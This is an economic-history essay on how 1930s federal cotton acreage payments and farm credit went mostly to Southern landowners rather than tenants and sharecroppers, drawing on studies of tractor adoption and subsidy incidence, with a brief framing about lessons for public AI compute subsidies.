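# How farm subsidies and credit shaped who gained from mechanization, and what follows for AI policy

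## Cotton farming, tractors and federal farm policy before and during the 1930s

In 1930, tenant families with mules grew much of the cotton in the American South on small plots. By the end of the 1960s, larger farms grew it with tractors, mechanical pickers and hired workers, and most of the tenants had left the land. This change began in the 1930s, when the federal government paid landowners to take cotton land out of production and offered farmers cheaper credit through new and reorganized lenders. Tractors spread in the same decade. Fligstein (1983), in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, counts about 416,000 fewer white tenants and 313,000 fewer Black tenants in the South in 1950 than in 1930, a drop of roughly half for each group.

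The episode is an early case of a general question about who gains from a labor-saving machine when the government pays and lends to the people who might buy it. The gain could go to the buyers, the manufacturers, the landowners, the workers who stay on, or consumers, who get cheaper cloth. The people who receive the government payments may not keep the gain, because rents, wages and prices all change afterward.

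People now ask this about artificial intelligence because governments have begun to spend public money on it. Some buy or rent compute (processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers) and allot it to universities and small firms. Some give tax breaks to companies that build data centers, and many are becoming large customers for AI systems. A compute grant may leave a university better off, or it may mostly raise the price the chips' owner can charge. A tax break may attract new investment, or it may reward investment that would have happened anyway. It is too early for long-run data on any of these policies, but county-level results exist for cotton, and economic historians have had decades to debate them.

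### The tenure ladder and the crop lien

*Landlord and Tenant on the Cotton Plantation* (Woofter, Blackwell and colleagues, 1936), a federal relief agency study, gives the fullest contemporary picture of cotton tenancy. It surveyed 646 plantations in the southeastern cotton states for the crop year 1934, counting as a plantation any tract with five or more resident families. People spoke of an "agricultural ladder", whose rungs differed in what landlord and tenant each contributed and received.

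| Rung | Landlord supplied | Family supplied | Family received | Average net income per family, 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage hand | Land, equipment and materials | Labor | Wages | $180 |
| Sharecropper | Land, house, fuel, tools, work animals and their feed, seed, half the fertilizer | Labor, half the fertilizer | Half the crop | $312 |
| Share tenant | Land, house, fuel, a quarter to a third of the fertilizer | Labor, work animals and feed, tools, seed, the rest of the fertilizer | Two-thirds to three-quarters of the crop | $417 |
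| Cash tenant | Land, house, fuel | Everything else | The whole crop, less a fixed rent | $354 |

Owners ranked highest. Cash tenants had lower average incomes than share tenants only because most cash tenants lived in the poorest districts surveyed; in the richer Upper Delta, their incomes averaged $561.

In practice, share tenants differed from sharecroppers in owning a mule and some tools. A cropper who saved enough to buy them could ask for a bigger share of the crop and work with less supervision, while a cropper who could not was a laborer paid in cotton. Tractors replaced the asset that had allowed sharecropping families to become share tenants.

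The average plantation in the survey had 907 acres, of which 385 were in crops, and housed 14 families besides the landlord's: three headed by wage hands, eight by croppers, two by share tenants and one by a renter. Twelve of the 14 were Black. After expenses the plantation earned about $6,000. The landlord took about $2,600, which had to include a return on property worth $28,700, and the 14 families divided the remaining $3,400. Both the landlord and the families were poor by national standards, but the families were poorer.

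Until about 1910, while farmers were still clearing new land, laborers became tenants and some tenants became owners. After that, more families moved down these ranks than up, because of the boll weevil, an insect that ravaged the cotton crop, and a run of years with low prices. By 1930, according to Woofter and colleagues, 58 percent of the Black men working in agriculture in seven southeastern states were tenants of some kind, 29 percent were laborers and 13 percent were owners.

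The arrangement depended on credit. A family with no savings needed food from late winter until harvest, and it could pledge only its crop. Under a crop lien, a merchant or landlord advanced food, clothing, seed and fertilizer in return for first claim on the cotton. Fligstein describes how merchants then used the liens as collateral to buy stock on credit from northern suppliers, so their own borrowing also depended on the coming crop. Landlords often took the merchant's place, borrowing from a bank for the entire plantation and lending part of the money to their tenants at a higher interest rate.

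The charge looked modest because lenders quoted it as a flat percentage of the advance. If a family paid $10 on a $100 advance and repaid it after three months, the annual rate was 40 percent. Woofter and colleagues calculated that tenants in 1934 paid an average of 37.1 percent a year on their living advances, while landlords paid between 10 and 16 percent on their own short-term loans. Lenders justified the gap by the risk of default, but the evidence that Woofter and colleagues cite does not support this. In a 1928 study of 588 North Carolina croppers, lenders charged a flat 19 percent on advances and lost 5 percent to bad debts.

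Besides making tenants poor, the lien left croppers with nothing to offer any other lender, public or private, because the landlord already held first claim on the crop. It also kept families growing cotton, because lenders wanted a crop they could sell. When the price of cotton fell, people in debt planted more of it to pay their debts, which pushed the price down further.

### The harvest labor constraint

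Tractors could do much of the work on a cotton farm by the late 1920s. Early models plowed well but were too heavy and too low to pass through a growing crop. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) identifies International Harvester's 1924 Farmall as the first general-purpose tractor able to cultivate between rows. But no machine on the market could pick cotton, so workers picked it by hand, and planters far from any town could not count on finding enough of them in the fall.

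Planters secured labor for the harvest by keeping pickers on the farm all year. They preferred large families and allotted land largely by the number of workers in each family. A sharecropper with a half share in a standing crop was also unlikely to leave in September for a better wage elsewhere. In *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South* (1985), the economic historian Warren Whatley explains the South's slow mechanization by arguing that the annual contracts planters used to secure labor discouraged them from mechanizing only part of the work.

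Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, report that replacing mules with tractors in planting and cultivation was associated with a reduction in labor of about 30 percent. Suppose a plantation needs ten families to pick its crop. With a tractor, seven could handle the spring and summer work, but the October picking would still take ten. If all ten families are sharecroppers, each still receives half of what its plot yields, however few hours it worked before the harvest. The landlord saves on mules and feed, but unless the contract changes, the saving in labor goes entirely to the families as free time.

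The main weakness in this argument is that contracts could change. Some of the mechanized plantations that Woofter and colleagues describe did the heavy machine work for all their tenants and either charged it against the tenants' crops or cut the tenants' share. Lee Alston, another economic historian, therefore reverses the causal link between tenancy and tractors. He argues that tractors made hired labor easier to supervise and so reduced the need for tenants. *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (Whatley 1987) lists small farms, cheap labor, the cotton plant itself and the southern environment as the explanations that newer studies favored over Whatley's own. The plant alone cannot be the reason, since California mechanized its cotton before the South did, but that doesn't show that contracts were the reason, because California differed from Mississippi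 in other ways too.

It seems safest to treat the harvest as a cost that planters had to weigh, and a heavy one where wage labor was scarce. It made a half-mechanized plantation less attractive than a half-mechanized wheat farm, but planters could still half-mechanize, especially in years when unemployment was high and they could expect to hire pickers by the day.

### Prices, payments and loans, 1932 to 1936

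Between 1928 and 1932, the stock of unsold American cotton rose from 2.3 million to 9.7 million bales, by Fligstein's figures, and in 1932 the price fell to 6 cents a pound. Planters and merchants had usually survived earlier slumps, but in the Depression they faced ruin along with their tenants. About a quarter of a million people a year had moved from the rural South to the cities in the 1920s, but tenants could no longer easily leave once the factories stopped hiring.

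The Agricultural Adjustment Act, one of two laws that followed in 1933, created an agency that paid farmers to plant less of certain crops. Both the act and the agency were known as the AAA. These acreage payments were meant to raise farm incomes directly and also to raise crop prices by reducing the harvest. A tax on processing the crops funded the payments, and the agency made its contracts with landowners. The American Farm Bureau Federation, whose members were mostly well-off owners, had lobbied hard for the act.

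The Farm Credit Act of the same year reorganized federal farm lending under a Farm Credit Administration. Federal land banks, which dated from 1916, refinanced mortgages, and about 600 new local Production Credit Associations made loans to cover the season's costs. Borrowers with collateral got easier terms than private lenders offered.

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down the first AAA program. Within weeks, Congress replaced it with payments for soil conservation, funded from the general budget instead of a processing tax. *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) treats the two as versions of one program, since both paid farmers who agreed to control production.

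The mechanical picker came later still, in the 1940s, and spread after the Second World War. Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* follows its spread from 1949 to 1964. So throughout the years when the AAA was cutting cotton acreage, planters who bought tractors still needed people to pick the cotton.

In 1934 International Harvester began selling a smaller and cheaper general-purpose tractor, sized to replace a single horse or mule. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* credits that model with starting the tractor's spread in the South. The machine best suited to southern farms went on sale within about a year of the first acreage payments and the new loans, so timing alone cannot show which of the three led farmers to buy. The statistical studies have to compare counties instead.

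### How far the tractor had spread

The share of American farms with tractors rose from 3.6 percent in 1920 to 16.8 percent in 1930, 32.4 percent in 1940 and 80 percent in 1960, according to Fishback and colleagues. The official count, in USDA's *Specified Farm Equipment for the United States*, also gives 3.6 percent for 1920 but is lower afterward. Olmstead and Rhode reproduce the official series and break it down by region.

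| Percent of farms with tractors | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1959 or 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Fishback and colleagues | 3.6 | 16.8 | 32.4 | 80 |
| United States, USDA | 3.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 72.3 |
| South Atlantic (includes Georgia and the Carolinas) | 0.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 55.8 |
| East South Central (includes Alabama and Mississippi) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 47.2 |
| West South Central (includes Texas and Arkansas) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 14.9 | 62.7 |

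The official count is the more reliable measure of the share's level. The share rose by about 70 percent in one series and 90 percent in the other during what was then the worst decade for American farming.

The regional rows are more informative about cotton. In the old plantation states east of the Mississippi, only about one farm in twenty had a tractor in 1940, after seven years of payments and loans. Most of the South's growth in tractor use during the 1930s happened further west. This weakens the case that tractors drove the tenants out, at least in the older states during that decade.

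The southern percentages need care because of how the census defined a farm. Woofter and colleagues point out that it recorded a plantation with 50 tenants as 50 farms. If the landlord owned one tractor, only one farm in 50 would be recorded as having a tractor, even if it plowed for everybody. Under the same rule, the share of farms with tractors rose when a landlord dismissed tenants and merged their plots, even if nobody had bought a tractor.

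### Incidence: who ends up with a subsidy

The incidence of a subsidy describes who ends up better off once prices, rents and wages have adjusted, regardless of who receives the check. In a competitive market, it depends on how readily buyers and sellers respond to price. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity they buy when the price falls by 1 percent.

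Now let the government pay renters of land a small subsidy of s dollars an acre. Renters want more land, so rents go up by some amount r. Owners respond to that rise by offering more land, in proportion to e_S. Renters respond to the part of the subsidy they still have, s − r, in proportion to e_D. The market settles where the extra land on offer equals the extra land wanted:

e_S × r = e_D × (s − r)

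Solving for r gives the owners' part, and the rest stays with the renters:

**Share kept by buyers = e_S / (e_S + e_D)**

**Share kept by sellers = e_D / (e_S + e_D)**

The supply of farmland is nearly fixed, so this example uses a low supply elasticity, e_S = 0.1, and a demand elasticity of e_D = 0.9. Renters keep 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 percent, of a subsidy, and owners get 90 percent. If an acre rents for $10 and the government gives the renter $1, the rent rises to $10.90 and the renter is ten cents ahead. If the government gave the dollar to the owner instead, the rent would fall to $9.90, and the renter and owner would each gain the same amount as before.

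Tractors are different because factories can build more of them. With e_S well above e_D, most of a subsidy on tractors would stay with the farmers who bought them. The formula is only a rough guide, since it assumes competition, and by the early 1930s seven companies dominated the tractor industry. But it suggests that the important question for tractors was who could buy one at all.

Acreage payments fit the formula less neatly. Owners received them for leaving land out of cotton, which also reduced the demand for people to work it. When demand for labor falls, workers bear more of the loss the fewer alternatives they have, just as owners of land keep most of a subsidy because the land is fixed. Southern tenants had very few alternatives in 1933, so by this rule most of the loss would have fallen on them.

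According to Fishback and colleagues, Alston applies an incidence argument to tenancy in the 1930s, in which landlords could capture the government's money without evicting anyone. They could get tenants to sign over their part of the payment, or to accept a smaller share of the crop, because the tenants' other choices were worse.

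## How acreage payments went to landowners rather than tenants

The AAA's cotton contract for 1934 gave landlords of sharecroppers eight-ninths of the government's money. Landlords could often raise their income further by turning a cropper into a wage hand. The contract had a clause meant to prevent this, but officials rarely enforced it, and those who tried hardest to enforce it lost their jobs.

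### From the base to the check

A farm's payment depended on how much cotton it had grown in the past. The agency calculated each farm's base from the farm's average cotton acreage for 1928 to 1932 and its average yield. A landowner who signed for 1934 agreed to plant 40 percent less than the base acreage. Time's *Cotton Cut Canvass* reported late in 1934 that the cut for 1935 was 25 percent. About a million planters signed two-year contracts.

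The agency paid 3½ cents as "rental", as though it had leased the land, for each pound of cotton the idle acres would have yielded. It added a "parity payment" of 1 cent a pound, meant to bring farmers' purchasing power closer to its level before the First World War. This rose to 1¼ cents for 1935.

Farmers complained about the bases used to calculate their payments. Vance (1934), in *Human Factors in the South's Agricultural Readjustment*, mentions one whose base yield was set at 150 pounds an acre, though his land had never produced less than 250. At 3½ cents a pound, the error cost him at least $3.50 in rental for every idle acre. Farmers who had followed the agricultural colleges' advice to grow less cotton received smaller payments because their averages were low.

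Tenants had no base of their own, because the record belonged to the farm. Amberson (1935), in *The New Deal for Share-Croppers*, puts yearly labor turnover in the cotton country at 40 percent. When a family that had grown cotton throughout the base years moved, the landowner kept the record of that production.

County extension agents, who had until then mainly taught farming methods, handled the contracts. The landowner signed the contract, and on land worked by croppers and share tenants, the landowner also received the check and was supposed to pass on the tenants' part. The size of that part depended on the type of tenancy.

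Take a plot with a base of 15 acres of cotton and a base yield of 260 pounds an acre, which is what the croppers surveyed by Woofter and colleagues averaged in 1934. The 40 percent cut idles 6 acres, or 1,560 pounds of cotton:

Rental: 1,560 × $0.035 = $54.60

Parity payment: 1,560 × $0.01 = $15.60

Total: $70.20

A cash tenant could claim the whole rental payment. A "managing share tenant", who ran the plot with his own animals and equipment, could claim half. Other share tenants and croppers got no rental payment, only a part of the parity payment in proportion to their share of the crop.

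| Who worked the plot | Owed to the family | Owed to the landowner |
|---|---|---|
| Cash tenant | $70.20 | $0 |
| Managing share tenant with three-quarters of the crop | $39.00 | $31.20 |
| Other share tenant with three-quarters of the crop | $11.70 | $58.50 |
| Sharecropper with half the crop | $7.80 | $62.40 |
| Wage hand | $0 | $70.20 |

A landowner gained money by moving a family down one row, even if only on paper. The difference between a managing share tenant and an ordinary one was $27.30 on this plot, and it depended on how "managing share tenant" was defined. The same phrase appeared in the rules for the Bankhead Act, a related law that taxed cotton grown above a quota. One tenant who claimed to be a managing share tenant took his case to the Arkansas courts, and had to appeal after the trial judge dismissed it.

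The example is close to what families actually received. In the survey by Woofter and colleagues, the average cropper family got $8 from the AAA in 1934. The average plantation's landlord got $822, and all its tenants together got $108, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. A landlord who followed the written terms exactly still kept most of the money, so the terms alone could produce roughly the division that the survey found. The match doesn't prove that landlords paid what they owed, since plantations also had wage hands, who were owed nothing, and share tenants, who were owed more than croppers. Contemporaries often complained that landlords kept the tenants' money, and *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal 1944) concludes that many of the complaints were justified.

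### Why the contract treated croppers this way

In several states, a cropper was not legally a tenant. Book (1937), in *A Note on the Legal Status of Share-Tenants and Share-Croppers*, explains that a share tenant held a legal interest in the land and owned the crop, subject to the landlord's lien. In Arkansas, Georgia and South Carolina, courts generally treated the cropper as an employee who owned none of the crop until the landlord had divided it and deducted what the cropper owed. A Georgia cropper who sold cotton before the settlement was guilty of larceny. Texas, Tennessee and Mississippi treated landlord and cropper as joint owners of the crop. Even there, usually only the landlord kept accounts, so a cropper could hardly dispute a debt.

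At 12 cents a pound, close to the 1934 price, the cotton missing from the 6 idle acres would have brought the cropper's family $93.60, but the family received $7.80 in compensation. The contract's division of the payments makes sense if rental is a return on land and a cropper has no interest in the land. But Paul Bruton, a law professor who had worked on the AAA's legal staff, wrote that under the contract "the landlord has everything to gain and the cropper everything to lose". He thought the agency should have paid each side directly, in proportion to its interest in the crop, which would have given the cropper on this plot $35.10.

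That goes too far if the cropper kept the plot. In 1932, at 6 cents a pound, half the cotton from all 15 acres would have been worth $117. In 1934, half the cotton from 9 acres at 12 cents was worth $140.40, and with the parity money the family had $148.20, an increase of 27 percent. The landlord's income from the plot, before expenses, rose 73 percent, from $117 to $202.80. (The AAA wasn't responsible for all of the price rise. Drought and the fall of the dollar also pushed prices up.)

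Lewis (1935), in *Black Cotton Farmers and the AAA*, offers an explanation for the design that does not assume bad faith. Officials set out to raise each farm's total income and took no interest in how the people on it divided the money. No division was needed where one family owned the farm and did the work, and Lewis suspected that Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, and his aides had such farms in mind. On a plantation, the same payment went to the landowner, who already controlled the income of everyone else there.

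### The landlord's arithmetic

Now suppose that the landlord ends the cropping arrangement and works the same plot with day labor. Amberson reports a wage of 75 cents for a thirteen-hour day on one large Arkansas plantation. If the 9 planted acres need 100 days of work over the year, the comparison for 1934 is:

| | Cropper stays | Cropper becomes a wage hand |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's part of the crop | $140.40 | $280.80 |
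| Landlord's part of the AAA payments | $62.40 | $70.20 |
| Wages | $0 | −$75.00 |
| **Landlord's total** | **$202.80** | **$276.00** |
| **Family's total** | **$148.20** | **$75.00** |

The landlord gains $73.20, the same amount the family loses. In practice the gain would be somewhat smaller, because the landlord would have to buy all the fertilizer and would lose the interest on the cropper's advances. Still, on these figures the switch would be profitable until the wage bill reached $148.20, or about 198 days of work.

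Only $7.80 of the gain comes from the AAA check. The rest comes from the crop, and it depends heavily on the price of cotton. At 6 cents a pound and with all 15 acres planted, wage labor on the same terms would have left the landlord with about $109, compared with $117 from a cropper. A cropper's pay rises with the price of cotton, while a day wage need not. By helping to raise the price, the AAA may therefore have given landlords a bigger reason to end tenancies than the payments themselves did. (Wages in 1932 were probably lower too, which would narrow the contrast.)

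Woofter and colleagues provide some evidence from real plantations. In 1934, landlords of the 38 plantations that used only wage labor had an average net income of $2,992, compared with $2,714 for landlords of the 546 that used only croppers and share tenants. After subtracting a 6 percent return on the property, the gap widened to $1,500 against $918. Thirty-eight plantations is a small group, and landlords who relied on wage labor may have had better land or better access to workers. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the example, and planters who compared their incomes with their neighbors' would have seen it.

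Raising croppers' share of the payments could leave them worse off. When the department announced that tenants would get a somewhat larger share for 1935, Amberson warned that "unscrupulous landlords" would have a new incentive to give up sharecropping. Landlords had to share the parity payment only if they had croppers, so raising the croppers' share increased the amount a landlord could keep by not having any.

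### Whatley on land rights and harvest labor

Whatley (1983) argues in *Labor for the Picking* that the AAA and the Depression together led landlords to replace tenants and mules with wage workers and machines, years before anyone sold a practical cotton picker.

The program made the right to control cotton land more valuable. Buyers of American cotton did not cut back much when the price rose, so a smaller crop could earn more than a large one. Whatley cites an estimate that, from 1914 to 1929, a 1 percent rise in price reduced purchases by only 0.12 percent. The rental was additional income, and on the 15-acre plot it would come to $88.73 over the two years of the contract. If a buyer expected $54.60 a year in rental forever and could earn 6 percent elsewhere, the rental alone would add $910 to the plot's value. Nobody in 1934 could be sure the payments would continue indefinitely, but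 the 1936 law made the program permanent.

Landowners got all of that new value because tenants had no secure right to a share. A cropper could not sell a place on the plantation, borrow against it or take it to another farm. The landlord could decline to renew the cropper's contract in December and owe the family nothing for the increased value of the land it had worked. Whatley's point therefore applies even where no checks were stolen. If every tenant had been paid in full under the contract, the landlord would still have had a more valuable asset and a reason to remove other claimants from it.

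Whatley's second point is that the AAA reduced landlords' need to keep families on the farm until picking time, because there was less cotton to pick. After a 40 percent cut, a plantation that had needed ten families for the harvest needed only six. The dismissed families, along with others who had lost work in the Depression, were then available to pick by the day. As each landlord dismissed tenants, neighboring landlords who did the same ran a slightly lower risk of being short of pickers.

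To test the argument, Whatley calculated how many tenants landlords would have dismissed in 23 plantation counties of the Mississippi Delta if it were correct, and found that the actual losses were close to that number. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation assumed that every landlord chose to displace tenants, when some surely kept them and shared the payments, and it left out the falling cost of hiring pickers. Whatley acknowledges both problems and supposes that they canceled out.

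### The clause protecting tenants

The department knew about the danger, and Section 7 of the contract required the landowner to "endeavor in good faith" to make the cuts with as little disturbance as possible. The landowner was also, "in so far as possible", to spread the reduction evenly among tenants and keep the normal number of them. Tenants could stay in their houses rent free through 1935, gather firewood and grow food on some of the idle land, unless they became "a nuisance or a menace" to the landowner.

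Lawyers in the agency doubted that tenants could enforce much of this. A landowner who had promised only to endeavor could always say he had tried, and the qualifications left him to judge what was possible. The right to stay in the house was firmer, but a family could keep its house and still lose its crop. Tenants also had not signed the contract, which was between the landowner and the secretary of agriculture, and better drafting of the promises would not have solved that problem. If a landlord broke the contract, the obvious party to act was the department, which could cancel it and stop the payments.

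The department seldom took payments away from landlords, though losing them could bankrupt a plantation. Its Cotton Section also read the clause on keeping tenants in the landlords' favor, deciding that a landlord had to keep the same number of tenants but not the same people. He could therefore evict a family for complaining and replace it with another.

Tenants took grievances first to a local committee. According to Fligstein, it consisted of the county agent and respected members of the community, who in the South were usually planters. Myrdal reports that the committees were almost entirely white and that landowners were overrepresented. A sharecropper who complained had to ask his landlord's peers to rule against the landlord, and he had to keep living in the landlord's house afterward.

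After protests in 1934, the department set up a committee in Washington to review complaints, and it received several thousand. Amberson belonged to a Memphis group that had surveyed about 500 farm families and sent cases to Wallace. He was therefore a critic with a stake in the matter, but his account of the investigations is detailed enough to be useful. In one case, the investigator confirmed that a landlord had replaced croppers with day labor and recommended canceling the contract. In another, the investigator found that croppers had become day laborers but accepted the landlord's claim that he had warned them early in 1933, before the program could have influenced him. Some of the croppers swore they had heard nothing until 1934.

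The worst case Amberson describes was a 14,000-acre plantation in eastern Arkansas, which limited each adult worker to 3½ acres of share crop and moved the rest of the work to day wages. The federal investigator spent no more than six hours there, interviewed a few croppers, and did not look at the books. He told his guide he did not think he had heard the truth, but left that opinion out of his report. The department cleared the plantation and released its check.

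Myrdal thinks the clause may have slowed displacement somewhat. That seems plausible, since some landlords would have obeyed it out of caution or decency. He says it also did harm by reassuring officials and the public that somebody was taking care of the problem.

### The tenants' union and the 1935 dismissals

Tenants in eastern Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in 1934. Both Black and white sharecroppers joined the union, which was unusual in the South and alarmed planters. Amberson had a list of nearly 300 families who had received eviction notices, some for belonging to the union and others for trying to claim what the contract promised them.

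The union went to court to settle what Section 7 meant. Twenty-three families sued Hiram Norcross, a planter at Tyronza, Arkansas, to stop their evictions, and croppers funded the case by contributing a few cents a week. In 1935 the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled against the families, holding that they were not parties to the contract and could not enforce it. As a result, croppers could not use the courts to enforce the clause in the state where the union was strongest. However, the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, from an index to a Raleigh newspaper, lists a February 1935 story about a Judge Daniels upholding the clause.

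The AAA's legal division was more sympathetic to tenants. In January 1935 the agency sent a lawyer, Mary Connor Myers, to investigate in Arkansas. According to Fligstein, the Myers report strongly indicated that landlords were withholding tenants' payments, forcing them off the land or making them wage laborers. The agency never published it. Early in February, while the AAA's administrator, Chester Davis, was away from Washington, the legal division issued a new reading of Section 7 that required landlords to keep the same tenants, not just the same number.

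Davis came back, withdrew the new reading and told Wallace that he would resign unless the officials responsible were forced out. Wallace agreed, and Jerome Frank, the head of the legal division, lost his job along with several colleagues. People came to call this the purge of the AAA.

Fligstein's explanation is that President Roosevelt needed southern votes in Congress. Joseph Robinson of Arkansas led the Senate majority and Pat Harrison of Mississippi chaired its Finance Committee, and planters were among the most powerful people in both states. Croppers could offer no comparable political support. Most southern states kept nearly all Black citizens from voting, and *Labor for the Picking* counts this among the reasons siding with the planters was politically safe. Davis and his allies also ran most of the department, so keeping the lawyers would have meant replacing the people who administered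 the program.

In March 1935, Lewis wrote that it was unrealistic to expect anything else from an administration that relied on the South's dominant class. That seems right, since planters had helped win the program, sat on the committees that ran it locally, and had senators who could block the rest of Roosevelt's agenda.

The agency later began to pay tenants directly. This removed the simplest way of cheating them, but Myrdal points out that the landlord still took part of the payment on every tenant's plot and that wage laborers still got nothing. Landlords could also recover money from tenants paid directly. A history of the program from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says higher rents tended to cancel out the payments to cash tenants.

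### Do landowners always capture farm subsidies?

Evidence from recent decades contradicts the idea that a farm subsidy always ends up with the landowner. The cotton South fits that idea, and the incidence formula also predicts that landowners gain, because land is nearly fixed in supply.

Barrett Kirwan's *The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates* (2009) estimates how much rents rise when the subsidy on rented land goes up by one dollar. Kirwan compared changes in rents and subsidies on the same farms between the 1992 and 1997 agricultural censuses, because good land tends to have both higher rents and higher subsidies, which would distort a comparison between different farms. A 1996 law had fixed many payments in advance, which helped separate the subsidy farmers expected from the swings in crop prices that also affect rents. Landlords captured about 25 cents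 of the additional dollar, and tenants kept about 75.

The competitive formula would produce that split only if the supply of farmland were three times as responsive to price as the demand for it, which is hard to believe. Kirwan suggests that rental markets are not fully competitive, and found that landlords captured more of the subsidy where competition for land was stronger. A landlord with only a few capable farmers nearby may not risk losing a reliable one by raising the rent a few dollars an acre.

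Leases also adjust slowly. *Subsidy Incidence and Inertia in Farmland Rental Markets* (Hendricks, Janzen and Dhuyvetter, 2012) used Kansas farm records to estimate that landlords captured only a small part of a subsidy at first but more than a third in the long run. A five-year comparison may therefore understate what landlords eventually get. Even in the long run, though, tenants keep most of the money by this estimate.

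These results refute the claim that owners always capture farm subsidies, but they don't mean that southern croppers in 1934 kept 75 cents of each dollar. A modern tenant often owns expensive machinery, rents from several landlords and can drop one of them, whereas a cropper owned little and usually owed the landlord money. Rent studies also measure only how the subsidy is divided between landlords and the tenants who remain. They leave out families who have lost their tenancies, so they can show tenants keeping a large share of the subsidy even as the number of tenants falls.

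### Payment limits and farms divided on paper

Congress can cap the subsidy any one recipient gets instead of trying to change how landlords and tenants divide it. USDA's history of farm programs lists payment limits among the provisions of the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, and later farm laws have used them in various forms.

The main payment limit today covers the two programs that pay farmers when crop prices or revenues fall below a set level. For years it was $125,000 a person. The July 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, raised it to $155,000 and tied it to inflation, so the 2026 limit is $155,000 adjusted for inflation.

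The limit is weak because it applies to each person, not to each farm. Suppose a farm qualifies for $620,000 and the limit is $155,000. With a single owner, it collects $155,000. If four people run the same farm as a general partnership, each has a separate limit and the farm collects the full $620,000. The rules are meant to prevent sham partners by requiring each one to be "actively engaged in farming", which means contributing land, capital or equipment as well as labor or management. Labor is fairly easy to check, but management can consist of phone calls and decisions made far from the farm, and relatives can often qualify.

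Until 2025, a farm that formed a corporation or a limited liability company could usually claim only one payment limit, because the rules treated the company as one person. The 2025 law extended the treatment of partnerships to many such companies, so more farms can now claim several payment limits while keeping the legal protection of a company.

A stricter cap would reduce the largest payments but would not necessarily help tenants. If the cap had applied to each landowner, a planter in 1934 could have avoided it by putting some of the land in a relative's name, and each cropper would still have received half a cent a pound.

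## What the payments did to tenants and sharecroppers

The cotton contract gave landlords a reason to get rid of tenants, but tenancies were also disappearing because cotton was cheap, many tenants could no longer pay for a mule, and some landlords were going bankrupt. To isolate the effect of the payments, economic historians have compared counties that received more money with those that received less. Tenancies fell further where payments were larger, mainly because landlords planted less cotton and only slightly because they bought tractors. Scholars agree less on what happened to the families, because a landlord could also take the government's money by keeping them on the farm under worse terms.

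### Acreage cuts and tractors in 741 counties

Fligstein compared 741 cotton counties in nine states, from North Carolina to Texas, by the acreage payments they received in 1934 and how they changed between 1930 and 1940. In the average county, the number of Black tenants fell by 33 percent and white tenants by 12 percent. The number of tractors rose by about 130 percent, and cotton's share of farmland fell by about 10 percentage points.

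Payments predict the cuts in cotton acreage much better than they predict the growth in tractors. Differences in payments account for about half of the variation among counties in how far cotton's share of farmland fell, but only 7 percent of the variation in tractor growth.

Fligstein then added the possible causes of tenant losses to the equation one at a time. With only payments included, larger payments were associated with larger losses of both Black and white tenants. Adding the acreage cuts removed almost all of this association, as would be expected if payments removed tenants by taking their cotton land out of use. Adding tractors made no difference for white tenants and a small difference for Black tenants.

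The coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed. For each additional percentage point by which cotton's share of farmland fell, a county lost about 1.5 percent more of its Black tenants. A doubling of tractors went with a loss of about 2.2 percent. Multiplying these figures by the average county's changes, and doing the same for white tenants, gives:

| | Black tenants | White tenants |
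|---|---|---|
| Average change, 1930 to 1940 | −33% | −12% |
| Part associated with acreage cuts | −15 points | −14 points |
| Part associated with tractors | −3 points | about 0 |
| Remainder | −15 points | +2 points |

For Black tenants, almost half of the loss is unrelated to either cause. That part includes the effects of anything that affected all these counties alike, such as the Depression.

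These numbers are best treated as approximate because Fligstein measured payments in total dollars per county, without dividing by farms, acres or people. The agency paid for idle cotton land, so the counties with the most cotton tended to receive the most money, and they also had the most cotton to give up. A county with 4 percent of its farmland in cotton could not have cut 10 percentage points. Payments and acreage cuts would therefore have been correlated even if low prices had caused all the cuts.

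The tractor measure is also crude, because it records only percentage growth. A county that went from 5 tractors to 15 counts the same as one that went from 100 to 300, though the second gained twenty times as many machines. Crude measures like this tend to understate real effects, so tractors may have mattered more than the table suggests. The period also includes more than three years before the AAA existed. Fligstein concedes in a footnote that the models may be somewhat misspecified, but says that adding many control variables did not change the results.

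### Dealing with reverse causation

Landlords chose whether to join the program, so causation may have run the other way. A landlord who already wanted fewer tenants had more reason to sign a contract and leave land idle. Counties with many such landlords would then have received more money and lost more tenants, even if the money had changed nobody's plans.

Briggs Depew, Price Fishback and Paul Rhode (2013) dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts a policy but affects the outcome only through that policy. They applied the AAA's payment rules to farm output from 1924. A county that grew a lot of cotton in 1924 was likely to qualify for more money ten years later, whatever its landlords were planning in 1933. This let them test whether counties lost more tenants when their 1924 output, rather than their landlords' later choices, entitled them to larger payments.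 They looked at changes between 1930 and 1935 in the cotton counties, and controlled for differences among states and for many county characteristics. *How Successful Was the New Deal?* (Fishback 2016) summarizes the method and results.

They found that each 10 percent increase in payments per person displaced between 1.4 and 1.9 percent of Black tenants, Black croppers and white croppers. If each further 10 percent increase had the same effect, a county with twice the payments of an otherwise similar one would have lost an additional 10 to 13 percent of these families.

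This is better evidence than the comparison of 741 counties because it scales payments by population, covers a shorter period and addresses reverse causation. It also makes tractors less likely to have been the main cause, since Fligstein dates their influx into cotton farming to the late 1930s and 1940s.

But the instrument has a weakness, because counties that grew a lot of cotton in 1924 were also badly exposed when the price collapsed, and might have lost more tenants than other counties even without the AAA. The control variables should remove some of this bias. Nobody can prove that they remove all of it because, as Fishback explains, an instrument's validity depends on factors that researchers cannot observe.

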